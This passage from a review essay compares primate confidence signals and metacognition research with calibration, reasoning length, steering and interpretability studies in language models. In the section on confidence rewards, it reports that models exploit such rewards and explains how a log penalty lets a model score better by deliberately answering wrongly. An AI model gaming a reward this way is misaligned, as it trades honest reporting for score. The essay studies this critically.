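Other methods compare confidence with the correct answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that a plain reward for right answers encourages models to guess when they are unsure. In a method called RLCR, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits to Damani and colleagues, the model gives an answer and states its confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

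reward = c − (q − c)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

The choice of penalty affects whether honesty gives the best score. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest model with a 50 percent chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. Under the Brier score, the honest model would average 0.25 in the same situation. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit confidence rewards on practical datasets.

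RLCR trains a model to report its confidence well, but it doesn't use confidence the way the animals do. The reward for a right answer is 0.80 at 55 percent stated confidence and nearly 1 at 95 percent. A surprising success therefore gets a smaller reward than an expected one, whereas in the mice it had a larger effect. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same penalty and adds confidence in the reasoning that led to the answer.

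Training can also aim to match a model's stated confidence to its internal confidence. A prompt in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tells the model that it has "perfect privileged access" to its internal confidence. This claim goes well beyond the evidence, since probes of a model's own internal states have shown only a small advantage over probes of another model's.

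### Correctness minus the model's own probability

The reward closest to the animals' prediction error is the answer's correctness (1 or 0) minus the probability the model gave that answer. *SanSi* (2026) trains a decision model with this reward. A right answer earns 0.45 if the model gave it a probability of 0.55, and 0.05 if the model gave it 0.95. A wrong answer earns −0.55 or −0.95 at the same probabilities. The subtracted probability is specific to each answer, unlike the success rate used in GRPO.

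A short calculation shows what this reward does on average. Let pₐ be the probability of answer a, let cₐ be 1 if it is right and 0 if not, and let ∇ stand for the effect of a small change in the weights. The average update is

Σₐ pₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇log pₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)²

The last sum is the Brier score over all the possible answers. Rewarding surprising successes is therefore equivalent, on average, to fitting the model's probabilities directly to the correct answers. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses the direct method because it reaches the same optimum without the randomness of sampling. In three runs of *SanSi*, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the surprise-based reward gave slightly better calibration each time.

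The equivalence makes the resemblance to dopamine weaker evidence of metacognition. Ordinary fitting of probabilities produces the same average change without requiring a model to monitor itself. Likewise, a prediction error in an animal's brain doesn't by itself show that the animal is evaluating its own thinking.

In a limited sense, *SanSi* learns from its own confidence, because the probability it gives an answer determines how much the outcome changes its weights. The training program compares the probability with the outcome, but that program could reasonably be counted as part of the learning system, just as the dopamine neurons are part of the mouse. The mouse still has those neurons after it masters the task and keeps adjusting its choices, whereas a model with fixed weights is no longer connected to its training program.

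## How transformers differ from primate confidence circuits

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, differs from a monkey's brain in other ways besides its fixed weights. A difference affects function if it changes what information a confidence signal can carry or what the system can do with it, and is otherwise only a difference of implementation.

### Noise in the evidence and randomness in the answer

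The noise in a monkey's neurons affects its confidence as well as its choice. In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016) varied the motion strength from one video frame to the next while keeping its average the same. Recordings from visual areas MT and MST showed that this mainly increased the variance of the evidence, especially when the motion was weak. People and monkeys answered faster and more confidently, although they were no more accurate.

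Accumulation to a bound explains this result. When the motion favors neither direction and noise adds a variance of σ² per second, the running total takes B²/σ² seconds on average to reach a bound at B or −B, so doubling the variance halves the time. Quick decisions usually come from strong motion, so they produce high confidence even when noise caused them. Primates therefore don't reliably detect how noisy their evidence is on a given trial, and it would be unfair to require this of a language model.

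In monkeys, noise changes the decision variable itself, but a language model has no such noise in its logits. Its answers vary mainly because a sampling program draws each token at random according to its probability. If answer A has a probability of 70 percent and answer B has 30 percent, the program will pick B on about three runs in ten, even though the logit difference favors A by 0.85 on every run.

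Sampling complicates tests of error detection. The logit difference between answers A and B is never evidence against the answer it favors. But if the logits favor A and the sampling program picks B, a first-order readout can correctly give B only, say, a 30 percent chance of being right, much as an observer can notice a slip of the hand. Before treating a model's rejection of its own answer as second-order, experimenters should check whether sampling had picked an answer to which the model had assigned a low probability.

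Sampling during written reasoning acts more like neural noise. Each sampled token becomes input for the next, so two runs on the same problem can reach the final answer with different evidence.

Even without sampling, a model's logits can vary slightly between runs on the same input, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can change the last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that processing a request alone or alongside others can change this order, and that the tiny difference can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close. Thinking Machines Lab, a company quoted by Willison (2025), attributes varying outputs mainly to changes in server load. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that more precise arithmetic nearly eliminates the variation. LMSYS's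 *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes even sampled answers repeatable by fixing the random seed, though its repeatable mode runs about 34 percent slower on average.

Primate neurons are noisy and a transformer's computation is deterministic, but this difference is mostly one of implementation. Confidence is useful whenever a system can be wrong for reasons it can't directly detect, and gaps in a model's knowledge or irrelevant details in an image can cause such errors without any randomness. The one functional consequence is that a monkey can improve its evidence by looking at the same picture again, because the noise partly averages out, while a model that directly answers the same prompt again computes the same logits and repeats its mistake.

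### Decision time and the length of reasoning

When a monkey accumulates evidence to a bound, a long decision is a sign that the evidence was weak. Zylberberg and Shadlen could distinguish slow decisions from fast ones with an AUROC of 0.85, using the firing of LIP neurons shortly before the eye movement.

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard. A direct one-token answer therefore has no decision time that could indicate difficulty.

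The fixed amount of computation also limits how well a model can add up evidence. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models one letter per turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard condition had 40 letters, about 22 of one and 18 of the other. A model could in principle have updated a running difference at each turn, much as LIP neurons add up motion evidence. But when the models answered directly, they relied mostly on the last few letters, and on average they did no better than an uninformed guess except when the difference was large. When they could reason in writing first, they recounted the letters and gave them nearly equal weight.

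The length of this reasoning depended much more on the number of letters than on how close the counts were. Weak evidence, by contrast, is a major cause of delay in a monkey's decision. A long written answer may only mean that the task has many steps.

The length of a reasoning trace does help predict mistakes, though. On four sets of questions, *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, but the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped considerably. Question difficulty can't fully explain the difference. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small reasoning models attempt each of 150 mathematics problems ten times and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The wrong attempts were on average 5,541 tokens longer for one model and 5,910 longer for the other.

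Length is less useful on unfamiliar tasks. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that length predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 on a set of mathematics problems, but these fell by 0.079 to 0.220 on benchmarks it had not been fitted to. Length worked about as well for models without special training in reasoning, so its predictive power doesn't seem to come from that training.

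*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) could also predict whether an answer was correct from how the model's uncertainty changed as it wrote. The final level of certainty can be less informative than these changes. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) interrupted models at several points in their reasoning and asked for an answer. The answers became more consistent as the reasoning continued, and by the end they were consistent whether they were right or wrong.

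A language model's confidence in an answer also tends to rise suddenly. In 3,119 traces, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that the largest increase at any single step was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and that models wrote much of their reasoning afterwards. Confidence built from many small samples would grow more gradually. The sudden rise may suit the task, since one calculation can settle a mathematics problem, whereas judging the direction of weakly moving dots takes more than one glimpse.

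The best evidence that confidence affects the length of reasoning comes from *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026), which studied three models that often propose an answer and then go back to check it. The models proposed an answer about eight times per run, but about 87 percent of runs contained only one distinct answer. At these points, the researchers asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9, then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from the average activations for high ratings.

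Steering toward high confidence after a proposal shortened the remaining reasoning by an average of 1,323 tokens and about four proposals. Steering toward low confidence lengthened it by 2,511 tokens and about five proposals. Neither reduced accuracy much. The models behaved somewhat as if they kept checking until their confidence was high enough, although Cheng and colleagues caution that they may not normally use this direction as strongly as steering does. The models also sometimes stopped without being confident, giving the time they had already spent as the reason.

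In these experiments confidence influences time, but in Kiani and Shadlen's account of the monkeys, time also influences confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found lower confidence after longer reasoning in models that accept images, but hard questions could cause both. Experimenters could test for a direct influence by adding neutral filler to a model's reasoning and then asking how confident it is. In a related intervention, *U-Space* found that some of its measures of uncertainty rose and others fell as the reasoning got longer, depending on how they combined the tokens. An experimenter's measure can therefore depend on length even if the model's own judgment doesn't.

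The difference in time matters functionally when a model answers directly. Unlike a primate, the model cannot use the time a decision took as a cue to confidence, or keep gathering evidence when the decision is close. Other information in the model could still serve as confidence. Reasoning models can take longer, but nobody has shown that they use the length of their reasoning as evidence about whether they are right.

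### Remembering what was chosen

A system needs a record of a past choice to judge it. An animal can sometimes use its own action, such as where it is looking, as that record. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026), monkeys ended their decision about the direction of moving dots by looking at a neutral target, which made the dots vanish. They then followed a moving point back to the center of the screen before reporting the direction. No movement revealed the choice before the report, so the monkeys had to keep it, or the evidence for it, in their brains.

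A language model has an exact record of its answer because the text remains in its input. It can also use its earlier text as memory. In the letter-counting experiment, the models used the counts they had written down to produce their final answers. The written record is less reliable about the reasons for an answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models mentioned the hints that had influenced their answers less than half the time.

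Text can also strengthen a model's commitment to an answer without adding evidence. When Cheng and colleagues inserted a confident sentence after a proposed answer, the models became more likely to finish soon afterwards, but a neutral sentence had about 40 to 70 percent of the same effect. Models also give their answers high probabilities after reasoning, which *The Cost of Reasoning* likewise attributes to commitment to what they have written rather than to less uncertainty about whether it is right.

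Storing the choice as text is a difference of implementation. It becomes a functional difference if the model evaluates its answer from the text alone. The model could then check whether the answer is plausible, but it would miss any sign of trouble that occurred while it was producing the answer and left no trace in the words. Lindsey's experiment with inserted words suggests that some models can also use their earlier activations.

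### Neurons and directions

Physiologists describe confidence using neurons, while language model researchers mostly use directions in activation space. These descriptions are similar. The confidence signal that Zylberberg and Shadlen decoded from LIP is a weighted sum of many neurons' firing, and the weights define a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. The unweighted average of these neurons' firing predicted the choice as well as the most informative group of them did, but it predicted accuracy poorly.

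In both systems, the direction for confidence differs from the one for choosing or committing to an answer. The cosine between these directions was 0.25 in LIP and averaged 0.028 in the models that Cheng and colleagues studied. Unrelated directions have larger cosines in smaller spaces, so these numbers don't show that the separation is greater in the models. Two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.11 with 50 neurons, compared with about 0.01 in 5,000 dimensions. The steering results are better evidence that the models' two directions differ. Steering along the confidence direction changed both the models' ratings and their tendency to backtrack, while steering along the commitment direction had little effect on the ratings.

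An artificial neuron is a single unit in a layer. For several years, many researchers avoided studying neurons individually because each one seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. A common explanation for these mixed responses, called superposition, was that networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, so they use the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

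Work published in autumn 2026 challenged this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90 percent of them in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the number depends on what counts as one job. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in part of another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

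The Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron responded to a question about password-cracking software and to another about the author of a Gospel. The neuron promotes the word "John", which is correct in both cases and connects the seemingly unrelated questions. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled.

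A neuron that responds to a strange mixture of hard questions might similarly have the single function of making the model less certain. The three neurons in GPT-2 whose removal changed its certainty but hardly changed its accuracy may be examples. If current models have such neurons, researchers could follow one from question to question, much as physiologists do in a monkey. None of the autumn studies described here tested for such neurons.

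Even if a transformer's neurons are clearly interpretable, its confidence could be spread over many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons to process each token, but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. This makes it less likely that a few neurons explain a large model's confidence, though it doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one job.

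The best unit to use may also depend on the purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods for steering models. Similarly, a probe might be better for reading a confidence signal even if a single neuron is enough to change it.

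A confidence signal's function depends on what information it contains and how the rest of the system uses it, not on how many neurons carry it.

### Learned bets and borrowed words

Monkeys learn to bet over thousands of trials because good bets earn more juice. The confidence signal itself doesn't seem to require this training, because LIP carried it in monkeys that had never learned to bet. Those monkeys had earned rewards for choosing the right direction, so reward may still have helped shape their signal. Most experiments on human confidence give no reward or feedback at all, according to *A task-independent neural representation of subjective certainty in visual perception* (2015).

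A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, including the words they use to show how sure they are. People tend to write "probably" or "I'm not sure" about obscure subjects, and models tend to make more mistakes about subjects their training text rarely covers. A model that only imitates people's hedging will therefore hedge on many of the subjects where it is more likely to be wrong.

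Suppose half the questions on a test are about famous people and half are about obscure ones, and a model answers 90 percent of the first kind and 40 percent of the second correctly. If it bases its confidence only on the type of question, stating 90 percent for famous people and 40 percent for obscure ones, it will be perfectly calibrated. Its confidence will have an AUROC of 0.77, about the same as GPT-3.5 had on multiple-choice questions. But among its answers about obscure people, its confidence will be no better than chance at separating right from wrong, because it will be 40 percent for every answer.

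Later training can strengthen such habits. If developers reward a cautious tone on medical questions, the model can learn to sound cautious whenever a question is medical. It can also imitate the way an argument becomes firmer as it goes on. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a model whose reasoning moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", even though the answer was wrong.

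Imitation of this kind doesn't fully explain models' hedging. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared hedging in right and wrong answers to the same puzzles, controlling for reasoning length and model. On one set of puzzles, wrong answers contained about 0.4 more hedging words per thousand characters. A habit of hedging on certain topics can't account for this, because the puzzle was held constant. On a second set, the difference was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance.

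Feedback during a conversation doesn't reliably make language models better at judging their uncertainty. When Xue, Wilson and Xiong had models play ten letter-counting games in a row and told them after each decision whether it was right, the models became more confident but assigned less probability to the correct answers.

How a system learned to signal confidence doesn't determine how it produces that signal. Reward could teach a monkey to bet using a shortcut instead of monitoring its decisions, and training on text could teach a model to monitor its answers because that helps it predict the next words. But how a system learned does affect how much we can conclude from its good behavior. A model may express doubt sensibly by imitating what people wrote about similar questions. A monkey has no record of what other monkeys said about their bets, so a sensible bet on a new stimulus is stronger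 evidence that it monitors its own uncertainty.

How a model is trained may also affect how its confidence relates to its behavior. Cheng and colleagues studied two models trained partly through reinforcement learning with checkable answers. In both, activity along the confidence direction correlated with whether the model would commit to an answer (0.49 and 0.64). In a third model, which learned to reason by imitating another model's text, the correlation was zero, although the direction still predicted whether the next word would signal backtracking. The three models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference. Measuring the direction repeatedly during one model's reinforcement learning would be a better test.

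## When a confidence signal counts as a metacognitive state

A monkey that takes the sure bet after weak motion is acting on its uncertainty, but it may not represent that uncertainty. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, most researchers now accept that some primates can monitor and control their cognitive processes, but still disagree about whether this amounts to metacognition.

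### Being unsure and thinking about being unsure

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, the best-known skeptic, has argued since 2008 that beliefs and desires of varying strength can explain what the animals do. A monkey that only weakly believes the dots moved left only weakly expects juice for looking left, so it prefers the smaller reward that it strongly expects from the sure target. These beliefs and desires are about dots, targets and juice, not about the monkey's own mind.

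Much of the argument in *Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019) depends on the definition of metacognition used in research on people, which is thought about thought. By this definition, a metacognitive process has to represent another mental process, not just control it. Attention controls perception, for example, but isn't considered metacognition. Carruthers and Williams therefore require an animal to represent its uncertainty, though they don't insist that it have a concept of uncertainty. An animal might represent its uncertainty without recognizing it as uncertainty, just as someone can think that a shadowy shape in the forest might be dangerous without recognizing it as a bear.

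Carruthers and Williams accept that monkeys make flexible decisions, so their account differs from the associative explanations that the LIP experiments tested. In their account, a monkey facing a hard choice foresees that answering will probably lead to a dull timeout and dislikes that prospect. People appraise risks in the same way, and psychologists don't usually think this requires metacognition.

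Both sides have used capuchin monkeys as evidence. Capuchins easily learned to sort displays into sparse, medium and dense, but they almost never declined when a matched task replaced the middle category with an option to decline. In *Metacognition is prior*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009) concluded that declining can't depend on first-order psychology, because capuchins are good at first-order tasks and would otherwise have learned to decline. Carruthers and a colleague suggested instead that capuchins mind risk less than macaques do. In a later experiment, capuchins picked among six items instead of two, which cut their chance of guessing correctly from 50 percent to less than 20 percent. They then began to decline when it made sense to.

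The six-item result weakens Couchman and colleagues' inference, but it hardly favors Carruthers. With two options, confidence never falls below 50 percent. If errors carry no penalty and declining is worth less than half as much as a correct answer, even an animal fully aware of its uncertainty should always answer. With six options, confidence can fall to about 17 percent, so declining can become worthwhile. Going from two options to six would therefore have the same effect on an animal that monitors its uncertainty as on one that only appraises risk.

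Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment in which Nicholson and colleagues gave autistic and non-autistic adults two tasks, one modeled on the monkeys' opt-out task and one in which they rated their confidence. Scores on the two tasks were almost uncorrelated in both groups. The autistic adults did as well as the others on the opt-out task but were worse at rating their confidence, and the ability to infer other people's mental states predicted performance only on the rating task. Carruthers and Williams infer that the monkeys' task doesn't require metacognition, but they admit that people might instead have two separate kinds of metacognition, one for each task. Unreliable scores can also produce a correlation near zero, which was a problem when Cai and colleagues compared perception with memory in macaques.

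### What the skeptics' critics reply

J. David Smith, whose 1995 experiment with a dolphin was the first report of metacognition in an animal, co-wrote *Metacognition is prior* with Couchman and colleagues. They accept that first-order strategies can explain some of the early findings, but point to later experiments in which monkeys' decisions to decline followed each monkey's own way of dividing up the stimuli and not its history of rewards. This is a good answer to the claim that the monkeys learned to avoid certain pictures. It is a weaker answer to Carruthers, because the strength of a monkey's belief about a picture also depends on how that monkey sees it.

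Couchman and colleagues' better argument concerns a mechanism that Carruthers proposed. He suggested that when two plans are almost equally strong, a gatekeeper stops the animal from acting on the slightly stronger one and makes it look for more information. Couchman and colleagues reply that this gatekeeper is already a second-order process, because it assesses whether first-order cognition is likely to produce a correct response. That is true if it does assess correctness, but a mechanism could also respond to how close two quantities are without representing them as plans, or as the animal's own. Wei and Wang's simulated circuit chooses the sure target in roughly this way. Carruthers would say that the gatekeeper regulates the plans without representing them, so the two sides may agree about the mechanism and disagree about whether to call it "second-order".

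In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, the psychologist Robert Hampton defines metacognition broadly, as behavior that regulates some other performance and correlates with how good that performance is. He calls the mechanism behind it public if it relies on information that an onlooker could use equally well, such as a visibly hard stimulus or the animal's own hesitation, and private if it relies on information that only the animal has. A friend who asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology can judge this about as well as you can. But if a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, and only you know how the search went.

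By this test, many famous results are inconclusive. For example, the monkeys that bet well on a new memory task tended to make small bets after slow answers, so they could have relied on their own hesitation. Hampton's 2001 experiment provides stronger evidence. Monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then had to accept or decline a memory test before seeing the test. They were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on tests they could not decline. On trials with no picture to remember, they overwhelmingly declined. They couldn't have been responding to the test, which they had not yet seen, or to their own hesitation over it. Hampton concludes, tentatively and by elimination, that they used introspection.

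Carruthers and Williams object that the monkey only needs to have a memory, not monitor it. If the monkey still remembers the picture, the test looks promising, and if it doesn't, the small guaranteed reward looks better. Memories normally affect decisions in this way. The objection is strong, and it means the experiment is good evidence that the monkey has private information, but not that it represents its own memory.

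### Evaluation without concepts

The philosopher Joëlle Proust holds a position between these two. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), she defines metacognition as the abilities an individual uses to monitor and control its own cognitive activity. Conceptual metacognition uses beliefs about oneself and the task, as when a student thinks "I'm bad at dates". Procedural metacognition uses feedback from the activity itself, such as how quickly and smoothly an answer comes to mind. In Proust's account, these cues produce a feeling of confidence or doubt that guides the decision. A rat or a one-year-old child could have procedural metacognition without any concept of knowledge or belief.

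Such an animal must learn how well it generally does at a task, how its internal cues on a particular trial relate to success, and how confident it should be before it acts, given what it could gain or lose. Proust argues that learning the reward value of a stimulus contributes only to the last of these.

Some of the evidence supports this less well than Proust suggests. Proust writes that activity in rat orbitofrontal neurons correlated with accuracy and not with predicted reward, but those recordings can't fully separate the two. In another experiment, monkeys earned tokens for correct answers and lost all of them after an error. Before answering, a monkey could cash in its tokens and accept a timeout, and monkeys often did this when they were unsure. Proust takes this as a sign that they combined uncertainty with expected reward. Carruthers could instead say they were appraising a risk,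 since acting on a weak belief is more dangerous when there is more to lose.

Carruthers mainly objects that procedural metacognition makes the notion of metacognition trivial. The brain constantly monitors and corrects the body's movements, and it gives more weight to whichever sense is more reliable, but hardly anyone would call this metacognition. Proust replies that metacognition must meet two conditions. First, the activity must aim at information. An animal deciding whether it can make a jump fails this condition, because it is assessing its ability to jump rather than whether it knows enough about the jump. Second, the animal as a whole must experience the evaluation as a conscious feeling that it can act on or ignore.

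The condition about information is useful and easy to apply to a model answering questions. The condition about feeling is hard to apply even to animals, because nobody can show that a rat feels its confidence. Proust argues that animals need conscious feelings to weigh confidence against reward in a common currency. But Wei and Wang's circuit weighs a sure reward against uncertain evidence, and there is little reason to think it feels anything. Requiring the system to use its evaluation flexibly, and differently when the stakes change, would keep most of what Proust wants without the claim about feeling.

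Carruthers has since moved a little in this direction. He now accepts that curiosity and failed memory searches involve a representation with the content "unknown", and that animals decide how much mental effort to make from a signal of how hard they are already working. He counts both as a modest form of metacognition.

### What the signal is about

Suppose a monkey's evidence gives an 80 percent chance that the dots moved left, the monkey looks left, and some signal in its brain is at 80 percent. The signal might represent that the dots probably moved left, that the evidence is fairly strong, or that the choice is probably correct. One trial isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, but researchers can do so by varying the direction of the evidence and including trials in which the monkey's eyes slip to the wrong target.

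| Evidence | Where the monkey looks | Signal for leftward motion | Signal for strength of evidence | Signal for a correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for left | Left | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% for left | Right, by a slip | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% for right | Right | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% for right | Left, by a slip | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Unlike a signal for the strength of the evidence, a signal for a correct choice depends on whether the choice matches the evidence. The size of a decision variable, |d|, behaves like a signal for strength of evidence, so it can look like a judgment of the choice as long as the monkey always chooses the option the evidence favors.

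Correlations of this kind still don't settle what a signal represents, because any signal correlates with many things. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that, roughly, a signal represents whatever it has to correlate with for the behavior it guides to succeed. A signal that steers a monkey's eyes has to match the direction of the dots, while a signal that determines how long the monkey waits for juice has to match whether its choice was correct, whichever way the dots went. The same firing could therefore represent the motion for one part of the brain and the correctness of the choice for another. For a language model, steering and swapping experiments are better evidence of what an activation represents than a probe is, because they test how the model uses the activation.

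Even a signal that the monkey chose correctly may not be about its mind. Carruthers and Williams discuss chimpanzees that had to walk to a food dispenser after a memory test and tended to go promptly only when they had answered correctly. Carruthers and Williams argue that the chimpanzees only needed to judge that the picture they had just touched was the one they had seen before, which is a judgment about a picture. Similarly, a monkey's signal might mean only that the target it looked at is the rewarded one.

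The signal is about the monkey's thinking only if it responds to how the monkey reached its decision. For example, it should fall when the evidence becomes noisier, even if that evidence favors one side as strongly as before. Results so far are discouraging, since monkeys became more confident but no more accurate when the motion they were judging was more variable.

Shea has also argued that representing one's own representations is less demanding than it sounds. He thinks a reward prediction error already represents an expectation, because its function is to signal that the expectation was too high or too low so that the brain can correct it. If so, dopamine neurons meet a version of Carruthers's requirement without any self-awareness. But the prediction error could also have a simpler content, that the world has turned out better or worse than usual.

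### Why metacognition need not be conscious

We can describe a confidence signal completely by what it tracks and what it controls, without mentioning experience. Inferring consciousness from confidence therefore requires a theory of consciousness, and higher-order theories are the obvious candidates.

In David Rosenthal's higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner thinks that they are in that state, and the thought doesn't seem to them to come from inference. A monkey would consciously see leftward motion if it had a thought of this kind that it was seeing leftward motion. An estimate that its choice was probably correct wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't represent the monkey as seeing anything. Although these higher-order thoughts explain consciousness in Rosenthal's theory, they are usually unconscious themselves, since each would need a further thought to make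 it conscious. Critics object that babies and animals seem to be conscious without having thoughts about their own mental states. Rosenthal replies that the concepts these thoughts require can be very simple.

Hakwan Lau's version doesn't need thoughts of this kind. It proposes an automatic mechanism that classifies activity in the sensory parts of the brain as reflecting the world at that moment or as coming from imagination or noise. This is closer to confidence, but it applies to perceptions rather than decisions. Someone can see a bird clearly without knowing its species. The main worry about Lau's version is that it may be too easy to satisfy, since a network that learns to tell real photographs from generated ones does something similar, and few people would call it conscious.

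Butlin, Long and colleagues drew on this family of theories in 2023 for their indicator about monitoring which perceptions are reliable and which are noise. A companion indicator requires the system to have a general way of forming beliefs and choosing actions, and a strong tendency to revise its beliefs based on the results of that monitoring. In their 2025 follow-up, they still treat such indicators as evidence, not proof. A model's confidence in a trivia answer fits the monitoring indicator poorly, because a recalled fact isn't a perception. A model shown the blurred scenes would fit both indicators better if it registered how unreliable its view was and held off believing what it seemed to see.

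Comstock (2019) argues that metacognition is conscious by definition, since it is hard to see how anyone could think about their own thoughts without being conscious of them. That may be true of deliberate introspection. But if the definition includes consciousness, no experiment can find metacognition in a monkey or a model until we know whether that monkey or model is conscious, so the word becomes useless for describing the results we have.

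### Three standards and the monkeys that meet them

Researchers in these disputes are asking for at least three different things, each harder to show than the one before:

- **Information:** some state of the system separates its correct choices from its wrong ones, even at the same difficulty.
- **Separable evaluation:** the system acts on an evaluation of its choice, and an experimenter can change that evaluation while leaving the choice as good as before.
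- **Self-representation:** the system represents its uncertainty as its own.

Hampton's broad definition requires an animal to act on the information as well as have it. Proust's procedural metacognition is close to a separable evaluation, without the feeling. Carruthers requires slightly less than self-representation, since his bear example allows an animal to represent its uncertainty without recognizing it.

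| Finding in monkeys | Standard it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| LIP firing predicts accuracy in monkeys that never learned to bet | Information | Whether the brain uses it as confidence |
| LIP firing is intermediate before a sure bet | Information | Whether confidence can change without the choice |
| Firing in the supplementary eye field differs before high and low bets | Information | Whether these neurons influence the bet |
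| Magnetic pulses to area 46d impair metacognition but not performance | Separable evaluation | Whether the evaluation has evidence of its own |
| Monkeys decline memory tests they have not yet seen | Information, and self-representation if Hampton is right | Whether they monitor the memory or only have it |

*Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) cites evidence that doing a second task at the same time harms monkeys' confidence judgments more than the choices they are judging. Monkeys are also more confident about high-contrast images even when contrast doesn't affect their accuracy. Hampton infers that the choice and the judgment of it are substantially distinct. This goes a little too far, because the networks of Webb and colleagues showed similar effects while using one variable for both. The results are good evidence that confidence doesn't always track accuracy,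 but not that monkeys have an evaluator with its own evidence, like the one Fleming and Daw describe.

No monkey experiment clearly shows self-representation, and people may not meet this standard in such tasks either. Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon (2019), in *A similar basis for judging confidence in monkeys and humans*, point out that people often judge their confidence without true introspection or direct access to their memories. People say that they opted out because they knew they were unsure, but Carruthers and Williams note that people are poor at identifying what caused their own actions and would give this explanation whether or not it was true.

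Nobody has shown that monkeys represent their uncertainty as their own, so it would be unfair to deny that a language model's signal resembles a monkey's on the grounds that the model doesn't. The same applies to requiring an evaluator with independent evidence. Someone who prefers Carruthers's definition can consistently say that neither the monkey nor the model has shown metacognition, but then can't use the monkey as an example of what the model lacks.

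Even under equal standards, the same behavior can be weaker evidence of metacognition in a language model than in a primate, because the model may be imitating what people write about doubt. So a model shouldn't get credit for self-representation just because it writes "I'm not sure". If people's explanations of their own caution are weak evidence, the same words are even weaker evidence when they come from a system that learned them from people.

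A model might also pass a test that has not been given to monkeys. In Lindsey's experiment, some models' judgments about whether they had intended to write a word depended on their earlier activations. This is closer to self-representation than anything in the table, but it concerned intentions rather than confidence. Monkeys might do something similar if experimenters could find a way to test for it.
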